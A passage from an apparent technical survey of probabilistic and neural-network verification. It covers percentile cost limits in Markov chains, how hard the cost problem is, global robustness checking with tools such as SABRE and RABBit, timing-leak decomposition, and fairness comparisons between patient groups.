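For a joint limit, the method divides runs into two kinds, those that reach every threshold and those that don't. For separate limits, it divides them by exactly which thresholds they reach, which gives 2ⁿ kinds for n averages, because the policy may have to behave differently on each kind. In one example, each of two averages must reach its threshold with probability 0.8, so at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 of runs must reach both (the lower Fréchet bound). The policy that Chatterjee and colleagues construct reaches both on 60% of runs, only the first on 20% and only the second on 20%. Because the example also sets minimum expected values, every suitable policy must produce all three kinds of run.

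The hardness proof turns a logical formula with true-or-false variables into a search for a policy. The model is a ring with one state for each variable. In each state, the policy picks "true" or "false" for that variable and moves to the next state, going around the ring repeatedly. For each variable, the separate limits require the policy to stick to "true" and to "false" with probability at least one half each. No run can do both, so almost every run must stick to one value for each variable. The joint limit requires that, with probability at least one half, the chosen values satisfy every part of the formula. If some assignment makes the formula true, the policy can meet the limits by picking that assignment or its opposite at the start, with equal probability, and using it throughout. Otherwise, no policy meets the limits.

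Deciding whether such a formula can be true is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every combination of joint and separate limits. Chatterjee and colleagues do not prove that the problem is hard with separate limits alone, so a faster method for that case remains possible. With only a few parties, the existing method may be good enough, since five averages give only 32 kinds of run.

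## Percentile limits on accumulated cost in Markov chains

Many parties care less about whether some event happens in a run than about how much time, money or fuel the run uses. A percentile constraint limits this accumulated cost in all but a small fraction of runs. "The 95th percentile of the cost is at most B" means that the cost is at most B with probability at least 0.95, so it is a threshold property. If each party limits a percentile of its own cost, the parties can check a fixed policy separately. But if someone limits a percentile of a combined cost, such as the total, the separate percentiles may not be enough to determine whether the policy meets that limit.

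### Computing one percentile

*Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey, 2016) describes a simplified airport security procedure. Nine in ten passengers get a standard 20-minute check. The others get an extended check, which starts with a 15-minute stage and ends with a 10-minute one. Between these stages, there is a 0.2 chance of an extra 5-minute screening, and after each one a 0.2 chance of another. Suppose this is the Markov chain that results when a fixed policy decides who gets the extended check.

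Let u(r) be the probability that a passenger who has finished the first stage reaches the gate within r more minutes, and let s(r) be the same probability for a passenger who has just arrived. Then

u(r) = 0.8 + 0.2 · u(r − 5) for r ≥ 10, and s(r) = 0.9 + 0.1 · u(r − 15) for r ≥ 20.

For smaller r, both probabilities are 0.

| Minutes allowed | Probability after the first stage | Probability from arrival |
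|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.992 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 0.9984 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.99968 | 0.996 |
| 35 | 0.999936 | 0.9992 |

The 95th percentile is the smallest time whose probability reaches 0.95, which is 25 minutes. The 99th percentile is 30 minutes and the 99.9th is 35. The average is 20.6 minutes, which says little about any of these. (The paper gives an average of about 21.3 minutes and puts 99.996% of passengers at the gate within 30 minutes, but those figures do not follow from the times and probabilities in its description.)

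The verifier can find the percentile without filling in the whole table. Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, use binary search, computing the probability of staying within one budget at a time. The search needs an upper bound, and Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, give a formula for one that is certain to be large enough. For the airport's 95th percentile, the formula gives 179,820 minutes, or about four months. Even with a bound that high, the search takes only 18 queries.

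Once the verifier has the 95th percentile, it can check any limit on that percentile by comparing two numbers, as the hospital did with its stockout probability. The link between percentiles and probabilities also helps when the policy is not yet fixed. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses it to turn the search for a policy with the best percentile into a series of probability problems.

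### Why the size of the numbers matters

To compute the probabilities, Ummels and Baier replace a step that costs c with c steps that cost 1 each. The run time therefore grows with the largest single-step cost. Computer scientists call such a method pseudo-polynomial, because it is fast for small numbers but not for numbers with many digits.

All the times at the airport are multiples of 5 minutes, so the verifier can count in units of 5 minutes, and the largest cost is 4. If the standard check took 20 minutes and 1 second, the verifier would have to count in seconds, and the largest cost would be 1,201. That is about 300 times as high, although the description of the chain would be barely longer.

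Anyone who doesn't need an exact answer can round every cost up to a coarser unit. The percentile of the rounded cost is then an upper bound on the exact percentile. With the extra second rounded up, the standard check would count as 25 minutes, and the 95th percentile would still be 25.

A policy may also depend on the running cost. Haase and Kiefer give an example in which a run first costs 1 or 3, with equal probability, and the policy then chooses between a certain further cost of 3 and a gamble between 6 and 1. The budget is 5. Always taking the certain cost stays within the budget half the time, and so does always gambling. A policy that takes the certain cost after a 1 and gambles after a 3 stays within it three-quarters of the time. The states of the chain induced by such a policy must include the running cost from the start, so the chain itself may be large.

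### Two parties and their total

Suppose two parties each lose 100 with probability 0.04, independently, and otherwise lose nothing. Each party's loss is 0 in 96% of runs, so each 95th percentile is 0. The total is 0 only if neither loses, which has probability 0.96² = 0.9216. This is below 0.95, so the 95th percentile of the total is 100. If each party limits its own 95th percentile to 0, both will accept the policy, but an insurer who covers both and sets the same limit on the total will reject it.

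Adding percentiles can also overestimate the percentile of the total. If each of two parties independently loses 100 with probability 0.06, each 95th percentile is 100, and the sum is 200. But both lose in only 0.36% of runs, so the 95th percentile of the total is 100.

The percentile of the total depends on how often the parties lose in the same run, so even their complete separate distributions don't determine it. The table again gives each party a 0.04 probability of a loss, and compares percentiles with the expected loss and the mean loss in the worst 5% of runs (conditional value at risk).

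| How the losses coincide | Total exceeds 0 | 95th percentile of total | Expected total | Mean of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0.04 | 0 | 8 | 160 |
| Independent | 0.0784 | 100 | 8 | 103.2 |
| Never together | 0.08 | 100 | 8 | 100 |

Expected losses add exactly. Each party expects to lose 4, so the total is 8 in every row.

Each party's worst 5% of runs consists of the 4% in which it loses 100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so its mean loss over those runs is (0.04 × 100) / 0.05 = 80. For the total of the independent losses, the worst 5% consists of 0.16% of runs with a loss of 200 and 4.84% with a loss of 100, so the mean is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2.

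The separate figures add up to 160, and the mean for the total cannot exceed this sum. In the worst 5% of runs for the total, party 1's average loss is at most 80, because 80 is its average in the 5% of runs that are worst for party 1. The same is true of party 2. So if the insurer will accept a mean of 160 for the total, it can give each party a limit of 80 and let them check separately. If the insurer requires 120, independent losses would meet the limit, but the insurer can't establish this from the separate figures.

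The percentile is lowest when the parties always lose together, even though the largest losses occur in this case. The percentile doesn't depend on how bad the worst 5% of runs are, but the mean of those runs does. An insurer worried about large payouts should probably limit that mean.

An insurer who wants to limit the percentile can still get safe bounds from separate checks. A 95th percentile is never higher than the mean of the worst 5%, so the 95th percentile of the total is at most 160, however the losses coincide. The insurer can also check a stricter percentile for each party. If each party stays within its budget in 97.5% of runs, then by Boole's inequality both do so in at least 95%, and in those runs the total stays within the sum of the budgets. Here each 97.5th percentile is 100, which gives a looser bound of 200.

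### What it costs to check a combined limit

The percentile of a total is easy to compute once someone knows both parties' costs. If a step costs party 1 three units and party 2 five, it adds eight to the total. The total is a single accumulated cost, so the verifier can find its percentile with one search on one chain, as for the airport. This adds little computation, but the parties must reveal their costs.

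Checking a limit on two costs in the same run takes more computation. Suppose that, with probability at least 0.95, the policy must use at most 1,000 units of fuel and at most 500 minutes in the same run. The fully expanded chain needs a copy of each state for every combination of fuel and time used so far, which is 1,001 × 501 = 501,501 copies. Two separate checks need 1,001 + 501 = 1,502 copies in total. The numbers multiply in the joint check instead of adding, as they do with the record of goals reached in a joint constraint.

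With two costs, more than one pair of minimal budgets can meet the same percentile. In the example of the two parties with independent losses, both losses stay within budgets of 0 with probability only 0.9216. Budgets of 100 for party 1 and 0 for party 2 hold with probability 0.96, and so do budgets of 0 and 100. At the 95% level, either party can therefore have a budget of 0, but not both, and the calculation doesn't determine which one should. Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey (2017), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Chains with Multi-Dimensional Costs*, suggest fixing all the budgets but one and finding the last by binary search. *Multi Cost Bounded Tradeoff Analysis in MDP* extends percentile methods from one cost to several in models where the policy has not yet been fixed.

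If the costs are independent, the parties can combine their full distributions without a joint model, which is how 0.96² gave the probability of a total of 0. *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times* (2026) uses independence for costs that combine many independent parts by addition, maximum or minimum. Its tool, DICKENS, computes the beginning of each distribution exactly and bounds the effect of the rest. In a test on chains of quantum repeaters, which extend the range of quantum communication, DICKENS bounds the mean completion time to within 1% for up to 4,096 links when the repeaters succeed with high probability, while exact analysis of the Markov chain runs out of memory at 16 links.

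DICKENS computes moments, such as the mean, rather than percentiles, but a mean and a variance together bound a percentile. By Cantelli's inequality, the 95th percentile is at most the mean plus about 4.36 standard deviations. For the total of the two independent losses, this bound is 8 + 4.36 × 27.7, or about 129, compared with a true value of 100. However, costs from one policy in the same run are often not independent, so parties should not assume they can combine distributions in this way.

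### Several limits on one cost

Haase and Kiefer study what they call the cost problem, which is to decide whether the total cost of a run in a Markov chain satisfies a given formula with at least a given probability. The chain has non-negative whole-number costs and a final state that runs reach with probability 1. The formula can combine any number of limits of the form "the cost is at most B" using "and", "or" and "not".

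Separate checks are always enough to find the probability of a formula about one cost. Suppose the gate staff want passengers to take more than 20 minutes but no more than 30. From the table, the probability is 0.996 − 0.9 = 0.096. Any formula about one cost describes a set of intervals, and the probability of each interval is the difference between two values from separate checks. With two costs, separate checks may not be enough. If each party loses nothing with probability 0.96, the probability that both lose nothing could be anywhere between 0.92 and 0.96.

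The cost problem is still hard because the numbers can be large. Suppose a chain goes through a list of 40 numbers and tosses a fair coin for each, adding the number to the cost on heads. The chain has 41 states but 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, equally likely runs. The probability that the cost is at most B is the number of subsets with a sum of at most B, divided by 2⁴⁰. If no number exceeds 100, the total is at most 4,000, so a table of 4,001 possible totals is enough to compute this probability. If the numbers have 30 digits, almost every subset may have a different total, and the table may need about a trillion entries.

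Haase and Kiefer prove how hard the problem is for acyclic chains, where a run never returns to a state it has left, and for chains that may contain loops, such as the repeated screenings at the airport. Haase and colleagues later improved one of these results.

| Class or problem | In plain words | Result for the cost problem |
|---|---|---|
| PP | A fast procedure that tosses coins answers "yes" at least half the time exactly when "yes" is correct | Acyclic chains are complete for this class, meaning in it and as hard as anything in it, even with a single limit |
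| PosSLP | Does a given series of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, end in a positive number? | Chains with loops are at least as hard |
| PSPACE | A computer can find the answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes | Contains the problem for all chains |
| Counting hierarchy | PP procedures that can consult other PP procedures, to any fixed depth | Also contains it, which improves on PSPACE |

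"Fast" and "moderate" here mean polynomial in the length of the input, with the costs written in digits.

For an acyclic chain, a simple procedure simulates one run, adds up the cost and answers "yes" if the cost satisfies the formula. A small change to the chain turns any required probability into one half. The problem can still be hard in practice, because the probability of "yes" may differ from one half by too little to detect with a reasonable number of simulations. PP includes all of NP, and most researchers expect its hardest problems to take more than polynomial time.

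PosSLP is difficult because the numbers can become enormous. Starting from 2 and squaring 30 times gives a number with about 323 million decimal digits. Haase and Kiefer build a Markov chain in which the probability of one exact total cost is proportional to the result of such a calculation. An addition becomes a random branch between two parts of the chain, and a multiplication becomes one part followed by another.

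The problem is already this hard when one party sets one limit, so none of the hardness comes from having several parties. The hardness disappears when the costs are small whole numbers. If the policy is not yet fixed, the problem is even harder, and Haase and Kiefer show that it can take exponential time in the worst case.

### Counting runs in groups

The 2017 method of Haase and colleagues handles several costs at once, as well as negative costs such as refunds. With negative costs, they don't know whether an exact answer is always computable, even for a single cost, so they approximate the probability by leaving out runs longer than a chosen number of steps. This never overestimates the probability, and they prove a bound on the underestimate that does not depend on the size of the costs. For the airport, the bound requires 20,728 steps to guarantee an error of at most 0.001, although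 99.92% of passengers need no more than four.

Runs that use each transition the same number of times have the same total cost and the same probability, whatever order they use them in. The method treats all of these runs as one group:

1. It looks for a list of counts, one for each transition, that some run can produce and whose total cost satisfies the formula.
2. It works out how many runs have exactly those counts. The BEST theorem, a result about routes through a graph that use every edge once, gives this number through a formula, without listing the runs.
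3. It multiplies the number of runs by the probability of one of them and adds the result to a running sum.
4. It excludes those counts and repeats the search. It stops when the sum reaches the required probability or no more counts are left.

If a state has two loops and a run goes around each of them ten times, it can do so in 184,756 different orders. The method counts all these orders in one step, whereas a method that follows runs step by step must keep track of the intermediate totals.

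Haase and colleagues report that QUANT, a prototype of this method, can outperform PRISM, an established program for checking probabilistic models. The advantage should be greatest when loops produce many runs with the same counts, but there is little to gain when most groups contain only one or two runs. The approximation also has problems when the required probability is very close to the true one, because the verifier may have to keep raising the cap on the number of steps.

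### Simulated runs and discounted costs

Simulation avoids the difficulty with large numbers, since a computer can easily add 30-digit costs. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) applies the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits the error of a whole sampled distribution, to percentiles and to the mean of the worst runs. With about 38,000 independent runs, there is at least a 99.9% chance that the sampled probability of staying within a budget is within 0.01 of the true one for every budget simultaneously. The true 95th percentile then lies between the 94th and 96th percentiles of the sample.

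Since the guarantee covers every budget at once, twenty parties with different percentile limits on the same cost can share it without their chances of error adding up. Each additional cost needs its own guarantee. If the parties record two costs from each simulated run, they can also add the two within each run and estimate the percentile of the total, with a separate guarantee for that estimate.

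For the airport, the sample's 94th and 96th percentiles would almost certainly both be 25 minutes, so the true 95th percentile must be 25 minutes too. For one of the two parties above, exactly 96% of runs have zero cost. The sample's 96th percentile could be either 0 or 100, so showing that the party's 95th percentile is 0 might take more runs.

Developers often train policies on discounted totals, in which later costs count for less. If each step costs 0 or 1 and counts half as much as the step before, the total of an endless run can be any number from 0 to 2, so no finite table can list the possible totals. *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026) shows how to decide in polynomial time whether some single total has a positive probability in a finite Markov chain. Such a total exists exactly when a run can enter a part of the chain that it will never leave and reach a state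 there from which every continuation has the same discounted total. If there is no such state, the probability of staying within a budget rises without jumps as the budget increases, unlike in the airport table, where it jumps from 0.9 to 0.98 at 25 minutes.

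## Comparing two runs of the same network: global robustness

The constraints on the aircraft networks, the blood bank and the airport all describe what should happen in one run, or how often. A party may instead want a policy to be consistent. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, whose actions should not change drastically when the surroundings change only slightly. This condition is called global robustness, and checking it means comparing the network's outputs on two inputs.

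### Conditions that no single run can break

A network is globally robust on a box of inputs, with margins ε and δ, if every two inputs in the box that differ by at most ε in each coordinate have outputs that differ by at most δ.

Only a pair of runs can violate this condition, as with the office robot's two runs to the break room. For example, if δ is 0.2, braking forces of 0.7 and 0.3 at nearby inputs violate it because they differ by 0.4.

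Local robustness is easier to check because one of the two inputs is fixed. For example, a party might choose a photograph and require the network to give every slightly altered version the same label. The label of the original is then a constant, so the verifier needs only one copy of the network, as for the ACAS Xu rules. But a party can choose only finitely many photographs, and the results don't cover pairs of images that aren't slightly altered versions of them.

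Many relational properties come from computer security. *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) describes one called observational determinism, which requires any two runs with the same public input to produce the same sequence of observable outputs, whatever the secret inputs are. The paper formally defines a relational property as a set of sets of runs, so a verifier checks the whole set of runs a system can produce.

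### Checking two copies of the system

The standard way to check a relational property is self-composition:

1. The verifier makes a second copy of the system, with its own variables.
2. It keeps only the pairs of runs that the property compares, such as those whose inputs differ by at most ε.
3. It checks an ordinary property of the combined system, such as "the two outputs differ by at most δ".

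*Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009) traces the idea to work from 2003. *ct-fuzz* (2019) describes a combined program for detecting information leaks. It stops if the two runs are not comparable, and crashes if they are but an observer could tell them apart. If the original program never crashes on its own, it is secure exactly when the combined program never crashes.

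The drawback is the size of the combined system. Suppose the hospital requires that if demand in two runs differs by at most one unit each day, the platelet orders differ by at most four. Gross's chain for the stockout check has 5,209 states, so the combined system has up to 5,209² = 27,133,681 state pairs. Swapping the two runs makes no difference here, which cuts the number to about 13.6 million. A property of three runs could require about 141 billion triples. The verifier needs to visit only the combinations that comparable runs can reach, which may be far fewer.

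Comparing two runs of a neural network doubles the number of nodes but squares the number of cases. For an ACAS Xu network, the maximum number of cases rises from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰.

The two runs may also need to be aligned in time. In an example from Beutner and Finkbeiner, a program produces the same outputs whatever its secret is, but for one value of the secret an output comes a step later. Two copies run in lockstep would then appear to disagree. The verifier can let either copy pause, but it must find suitable pauses for every pair of runs. No algorithm can decide in general whether such pauses exist, even for systems with finitely many states.

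Other properties require a matching run to exist. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (Macedo and Pacheco, 2025) models a conference where an editor reads the reviews and then decides on the articles. Its first rule is that if a reviewer's own articles have the same assignments and reviews in two runs, those articles must also get the same decisions. An editor who picks arbitrarily among the reviewers' recommendations breaks this rule, even though nothing confidential has leaked.

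A weaker rule requires that, for any two runs, there is a third run that combines what the reviewer can see in the first with the hidden reviews in the second. The arbitrary editor satisfies this rule, but an editor who may base the decision on reviews of any article does not. Checking this rule takes more than two copies, because the verifier must also find the third run.

### Following differences through the network

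A verifier that computes the output range of one copy, instead of checking both copies together, can overestimate how much two outputs differ, because that range doesn't depend on how close the two inputs are. For example, if f(x) = 2x and x is between 0 and 1, the outputs lie between 0 and 2, so the range allows two outputs to differ by 2. If the inputs are at most 0.1 apart, the outputs actually differ by at most 0.2, so the range overestimates the difference tenfold.

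RaVeN, a tool that Fukuda and colleagues describe and build on, tracks the difference between the two copies at every node. It starts with input differences between −ε and ε and works forward layer by layer.

The difference between the two copies is easy to bound at a node that computes a weighted sum. If the node computes 3a − 2b + 1, the constant cancels, and the difference between its two values is three times the difference in a minus twice the difference in b. If a and b each differ by at most 0.1, the result differs by at most 0.5.

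ReLUs are harder because their effect on the difference depends on the signs of the two incoming values. If both are negative, both copies return 0, so the difference becomes 0. If both are positive, the difference stays the same. When RaVeN can't determine the signs, the outgoing difference lies between 0 and the incoming difference, and RaVeN encloses the possible values between two straight lines.

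This enclosure includes some impossible cases. Suppose the incoming difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. When it is 0, both copies receive the same value, so the outgoing difference must also be 0, but the straight lines allow anything from −0.1 to 0.1. Such errors can build up over several layers until RaVeN can no longer prove a condition that holds.

SABRE, the tool that Fukuda and colleagues developed, reduces these errors by considering cases separately:

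1. It computes bounds on the output difference, using RaVeN's rules and a linear program that covers both copies. If the difference can't exceed δ, this case is finished.
2. Otherwise, the linear program gives a pair of inputs that may violate the condition. SABRE runs the network on both. If the outputs really differ by more than δ, the condition fails.
3. If they don't, SABRE selects a ReLU and creates two cases, one in which the incoming difference is at least 0 and one in which it is at most 0. It then repeats the procedure on each.

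In each new case, an incoming difference of 0 forces an outgoing difference of 0, which rules out the impossible values. SABRE uses the linear program to estimate which split will tighten the final bounds most. In a small example network, splitting on the value in one copy gives an output difference between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting on the difference at the same node narrows the range to −0.067 to 0.15.

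Even with unlimited time, SABRE may fail to reach a verdict. After a split, an incoming difference of 0.2 can still produce any outgoing difference from 0 to 0.2, depending on the values in the two copies. SABRE never splits on those values, so some of the error may remain. Fukuda and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of split, but the tool would then need a rule for choosing between them.

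### Results on 817 problems

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems involving ACAS Xu, handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). They ran RaVeN first, then tried to solve the remaining problems by splitting them into cases. Of the comparison methods, ClasIS splits on values in a single copy of the network, and RandRS splits on differences chosen at random. The time columns give the average share of the time limit used on problems solved by at least one method that splits on values or differences.

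| Networks | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by ClasIS | Added by RandRS | Added by SABRE | Time, ClasIS | Time, SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 12 | 44 | 67 | 88% | 34% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 23 | 44 | 54 | 79% | 31% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 6 | 11 | 27 | 89% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 28 | 8 | 23 | 72% | 75% |
| GTSRB | 117 | 9 | 24 | 9 | 33 | 61% | 51% |
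| Total | 817 | 115 | 93 | 116 | 204 | – | – |

On ACAS Xu, with a seven-minute limit per problem, SABRE averaged about 2.4 minutes and ClasIS about 6.1. A third comparison method, DualIS, splits on values in one copy, as ClasIS does, but selects them with estimates like SABRE's. It added 98 solutions, only five more than ClasIS, so most of SABRE's advantage over ClasIS seems to come from splitting on differences.

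CIFAR-10 is the exception. When the two images could differ by at most 1/256 of the brightness range, SABRE added 5 solutions and ClasIS added 16. At 3/256, SABRE added 8 and ClasIS added 4. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that splitting on differences helps less when the differences are small, particularly in this network, which has many ReLUs with undetermined signs.

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 of 817 problems (39%), even with time limits of up to two hours on some image problems. The image results are also less global than the term "global robustness" implies, because each box contains only images whose pixels all differ by at most a small amount from those of one original. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, this amount is at most 12/256 of the brightness range.

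### One perturbation applied to many images

An attacker might look for one small change that makes a network misclassify as many images as possible, such as a pattern to print on a camera lens. In *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024) verify how many of 50 images the network must still classify correctly, whichever small change the attacker picks.

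Checking each image separately gives a valid but possibly low count of the images guaranteed to be classified correctly. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly when a score called the margin is positive. An attacker changes one brightness value in two images by the same amount d, between −0.3 and 0.3, and their margins become 0.1 + d and 0.1 − d. The first image fails if d is below −0.1, and the second fails if d is above 0.1, so separate checks guarantee neither image. But the average margin is always 0.1, so for every d, at least one margin is positive. This guarantee has the form "for every change, image 1 or image 2 is correct", so it doesn't split into separate checks, for the same reason that "soda or beer" doesn't.

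RABBit uses weighted averages of this kind to prove that no single change defeats every image in a group. At least one image in each such group must therefore survive, and RABBit combines these results to find how many must survive in total. It first sets aside every image that passes when checked alone, since no change can defeat those.

The bounds for the images have to be computed in a way that takes the average into account. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024), which introduced RABBit's predecessor RACoon, compared joint and separate refinement of the bounds on four networks. The proof requires a certain bound to be positive. Joint refinement succeeded on all four networks, while separate refinement failed on all of them. On one MNIST network, separate refinement raised the bound from −0.2 to only −0.05.

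But splitting cases jointly can take too long. If RABBit has time for 10,000 cases and splits two copies together, each copy gets only about 100 cases, because the case counts for the two copies multiply. Splitting the copies separately gives each one 5,000. RABBit therefore uses both joint and separate splitting.

Suresh and colleagues tested nine networks, each on ten groups of 50 images, with 50 minutes per group. α,β-CROWN, the 2026 competition winner, checked the images separately. On one CIFAR-10 network, it proved that at least 53.8% of images stay correctly classified, while RABBit proved at least 59.8%, or about 30 out of 50 instead of 27. Across the nine networks, RABBit's figure was 1.2 to 13.0 percentage points higher than α,β-CROWN's and 0.6 to 4.8 points higher than the best result from existing tools.

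A verifier that compares the images can still prove less than one that checks each image separately. RACoon also compares them, but it never splits cases, and it proved less than α,β-CROWN on all nine networks. Someone with only a single-input verifier may therefore still get a useful lower bound. RABBit's figures are lower bounds too, since it can fail to prove a property that holds.

### Which relational checks still split

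Relational properties from different parties can still be checked separately, because each is a complete statement about the fixed policy. Global robustness for all five ACAS Xu scores likewise splits into five checks, one per score. Each of these splits into two more, one that the difference between the two runs is at most δ and one that it is at least −δ.

A relational property of the whole ACAS Xu policy does not split into one check for each of the 45 networks, because two almost identical encounters may fall on either side of a boundary where the policy switches networks. If encounters that differ slightly in the time until loss of vertical separation count as nearby, the verifier must also compare the networks for neighbouring time values. Each of the five previous advisories has eight such pairs of networks, which adds 40 comparisons.

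The conference rule that requires a third run does not split into separate checks either. The third run must match the first in what the reviewer sees and the second in what is hidden. If we check these requirements separately, both always pass, even when no single run meets both, because the first run meets one and the second run meets the other. Finding one policy for two clients poses the same problem.

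### Recovering a relational property from single runs

Some relational properties can still be proved by checking one run at a time. *Decomposition Instead of Self-Composition for Proving the Absence of Timing Channels* (Antonopoulos, Gazzillo and colleagues, 2017) does this for programs whose running time might reveal a secret. The property to prove is that two runs with the same public input take nearly the same time, whatever the secret is.

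One of their examples is a program that checks a guess against a stored password. The username, the guess, and whether the username exists are all public. The program stops after 8 instructions if the username doesn't exist, and otherwise takes between 19g + 10 and 23g + 10 instructions, where g is the length of the guess.

The method divides the runs into two classes, according to whether the username exists. Two runs with the same public input are always in the same class. In the second class, every run takes 21g + 10 instructions, give or take 2g, where g is the length of the guess. The reference function 21g + 10 depends only on public information, so if guesses have at most 100 characters, two runs with the same guess differ by at most 400 instructions. The verifier finds this bound without comparing two runs, and the program is safe if an attacker can't detect a difference that small.

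This approach works under two conditions:

- Any runs that the property compares must appear together in at least one class. Classes may overlap.
- In each class, every run must meet a single-run condition that guarantees the property for any runs that share it. With a reference function, this usually means staying within half the allowed difference.

The approach also extends to more than two runs. For example, checking that "each public input leads to at most two different running times" requires comparing three runs at once. This property holds if every run in a class is close to one of two reference functions.

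Antonopoulos and colleagues prove that suitable classes and conditions exist for every such property that holds. But the proof allows the condition "this is a run of the program", which doesn't help in practice, so someone still has to find a condition that a verifier can check.

Sometimes there is no useful reference function. Another version of the password program stops at the first wrong character, so its running time reveals how much of the guess is correct. Dividing runs by public input can't remove this dependence on the password. In such cases, the tool Blazer looks for two groups of runs whose times differ because of the secret. In tests on 24 small programs, Blazer proved all 12 safe ones safe, in under 7 seconds each, and found a possible attack on 11 of the 12 unsafe ones. Someone must still confirm that inputs exist to carry out each attack.

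Global robustness is less suited to this method than timing leaks are. For timing leaks, runs can be grouped by public input into classes that don't overlap. Global robustness groups runs by whether their inputs are near each other, and an input can be near two others that are not near each other, so the classes have to overlap.

For f(x) = 2x, with inputs at most 0.1 apart and an allowed difference of 0.25, the verifier can use 36 overlapping intervals of length 0.125, each starting 0.025 after the last. Every pair of nearby inputs lies in at least one interval, and the outputs in each interval span only 0.25. Five inputs with 36 intervals each would give about 60 million boxes. If the allowed difference were exactly 0.2, no finite number of intervals would be enough, because every pair exactly 0.1 apart would need its own interval.

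A reference function that varies with the input can avoid these boxes. If a network stays within 0.02 of 2x at every input, its outputs at two inputs 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.2 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.24. The verifier checks the network one input at a time, and only the function 2x needs a comparison of two inputs. For the ACAS Xu networks, the lookup table they replaced might serve as the reference, if its scores change gradually enough. But the tolerance would have to cover the departure from the table that made one network fail rule 8.

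## Comparing outcomes between parties in Markov decision processes

A hospital that treats two groups of patients with one policy may require that patients in both groups have nearly the same probability of survival. This is a cross-party constraint, meaning one that compares or combines the outcomes of different parties. It compares two probabilities, each taken over all the runs for one group, whereas global robustness compares two individual runs.

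*Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for checking constraints on weighted sums of probabilities, such as "A's probability is at least twice B's" or "A's probability is at least 0.1 higher than B's". *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several comparisons at once and to events that must keep happening forever.

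### Values settle what verdicts leave open

Suppose each group has a representative who requires a survival probability of at least 0.8, and the policy passes both checks. The two probabilities could still differ by anything from 0 to 0.2, so passing both checks doesn't show whether the policy meets a hospital's limit of 0.02 on the gap. The hospital can check that limit by comparing the probabilities themselves. If they are 0.86 and 0.85, the gap is 0.01 and the policy meets the limit.

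The verifier computes each value on the policy's Markov chain, as Gross did for sepsis patients, with a separate calculation from each group's initial state. It doesn't need a second copy of the chain. Gerlach and colleagues point out that once every choice is fixed, one can evaluate each probability in such a constraint independently on the original model.

The same two values also settle other constraints:

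- **Sums.** If the hospital treats one patient from each group, the expected number of survivors is 0.86 + 0.85 = 1.71.
- **Ratios.** Group B's probability is about 98.8% of group A's, so a limit of 95% is met.
- **Products.** If the two patients' outcomes are independent, both survive with probability 0.86 × 0.85 = 0.731. If the patients compete for the same bed, the outcomes are not independent, and a limit on the chance that both survive is a joint constraint.

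Comparing every pair among ten groups means checking 45 differences, but this requires computing only ten values, one per group. All the differences are within the limit exactly when the difference between the highest and lowest values is within it.

Errors in the values add up, however. If each value is accurate to within 0.001, the gap is accurate only to within 0.002, so a computed gap of 0.019 doesn't prove that the true gap is at most 0.02.

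### Publishing a number between two values

Two pass-or-fail checks are sometimes enough to compare two values. Suppose the hospital promises that group B survives at least as often as group A, and the true values are 0.84 for A and 0.88 for B. If someone publishes 0.86, A's representative can check that A's value is at most 0.86, and B's representative can check that B's value is at least 0.86. If both checks pass, the hospital has kept its promise, and neither representative has to reveal their group's value.

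A number that is at least A's value and at most B's exists exactly when A's value is at most B's. When it is, A's own value works. Otherwise, any number at least as high as A's value is higher than B's.

The representatives still have to find the number, which they can do by halving the remaining range each round. With 0.90, A's check passes and B's fails, although the promise holds. This shows that neither value is above 0.90, so the next number should be lower. If A's check fails and B's passes, neither value is below the published number, so the next one should be higher. If both checks fail, A's value is above the number and B's is below it, so the promise is broken. Within ten rounds, the representatives will either settle the question or learn that the two values are less than 0.001 apart.

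Other comparisons split in a similar way. To check that two groups' values differ by at most 0.02, someone can publish an interval of that width, and each representative checks that their group's value lies inside it. To check that the values add up to at least 1.7, someone can publish a minimum for each group, with the two minimums adding up to 1.7, much as a planner divides a risk budget.

### When both groups depend on the same open choice

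Suppose the policy is fixed but the world model does not specify the hospital's staffing. Depending on the staffing, group A's survival probability p is anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9, and group B's is p − 0.01.

Separate checks give a range of 0.80 to 0.90 for A and 0.79 to 0.89 for B. These ranges alone allow a gap as large as 0.90 − 0.79 = 0.11, but that would require full staffing for A and minimum staffing for B at the same time. If both groups always share the same staffing, the gap is always 0.01, and the policy meets the limit of 0.02.

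Publishing one number doesn't help here either. Group B's value is below group A's at every staffing level, but no single number lies between them at all levels, because it would have to be at least 0.89 and at most 0.80. The representatives would need a different number for each staffing level, such as p − 0.005.

### Turning a comparison into one expected reward

The method of Gerlach and colleagues finds the true gap by optimizing the difference directly. Suppose each run of the hospital model covers one patient from each group. The environment strategy sets the staffing at the start of the run, and both patients are then treated under it. The verifier proceeds as follows:

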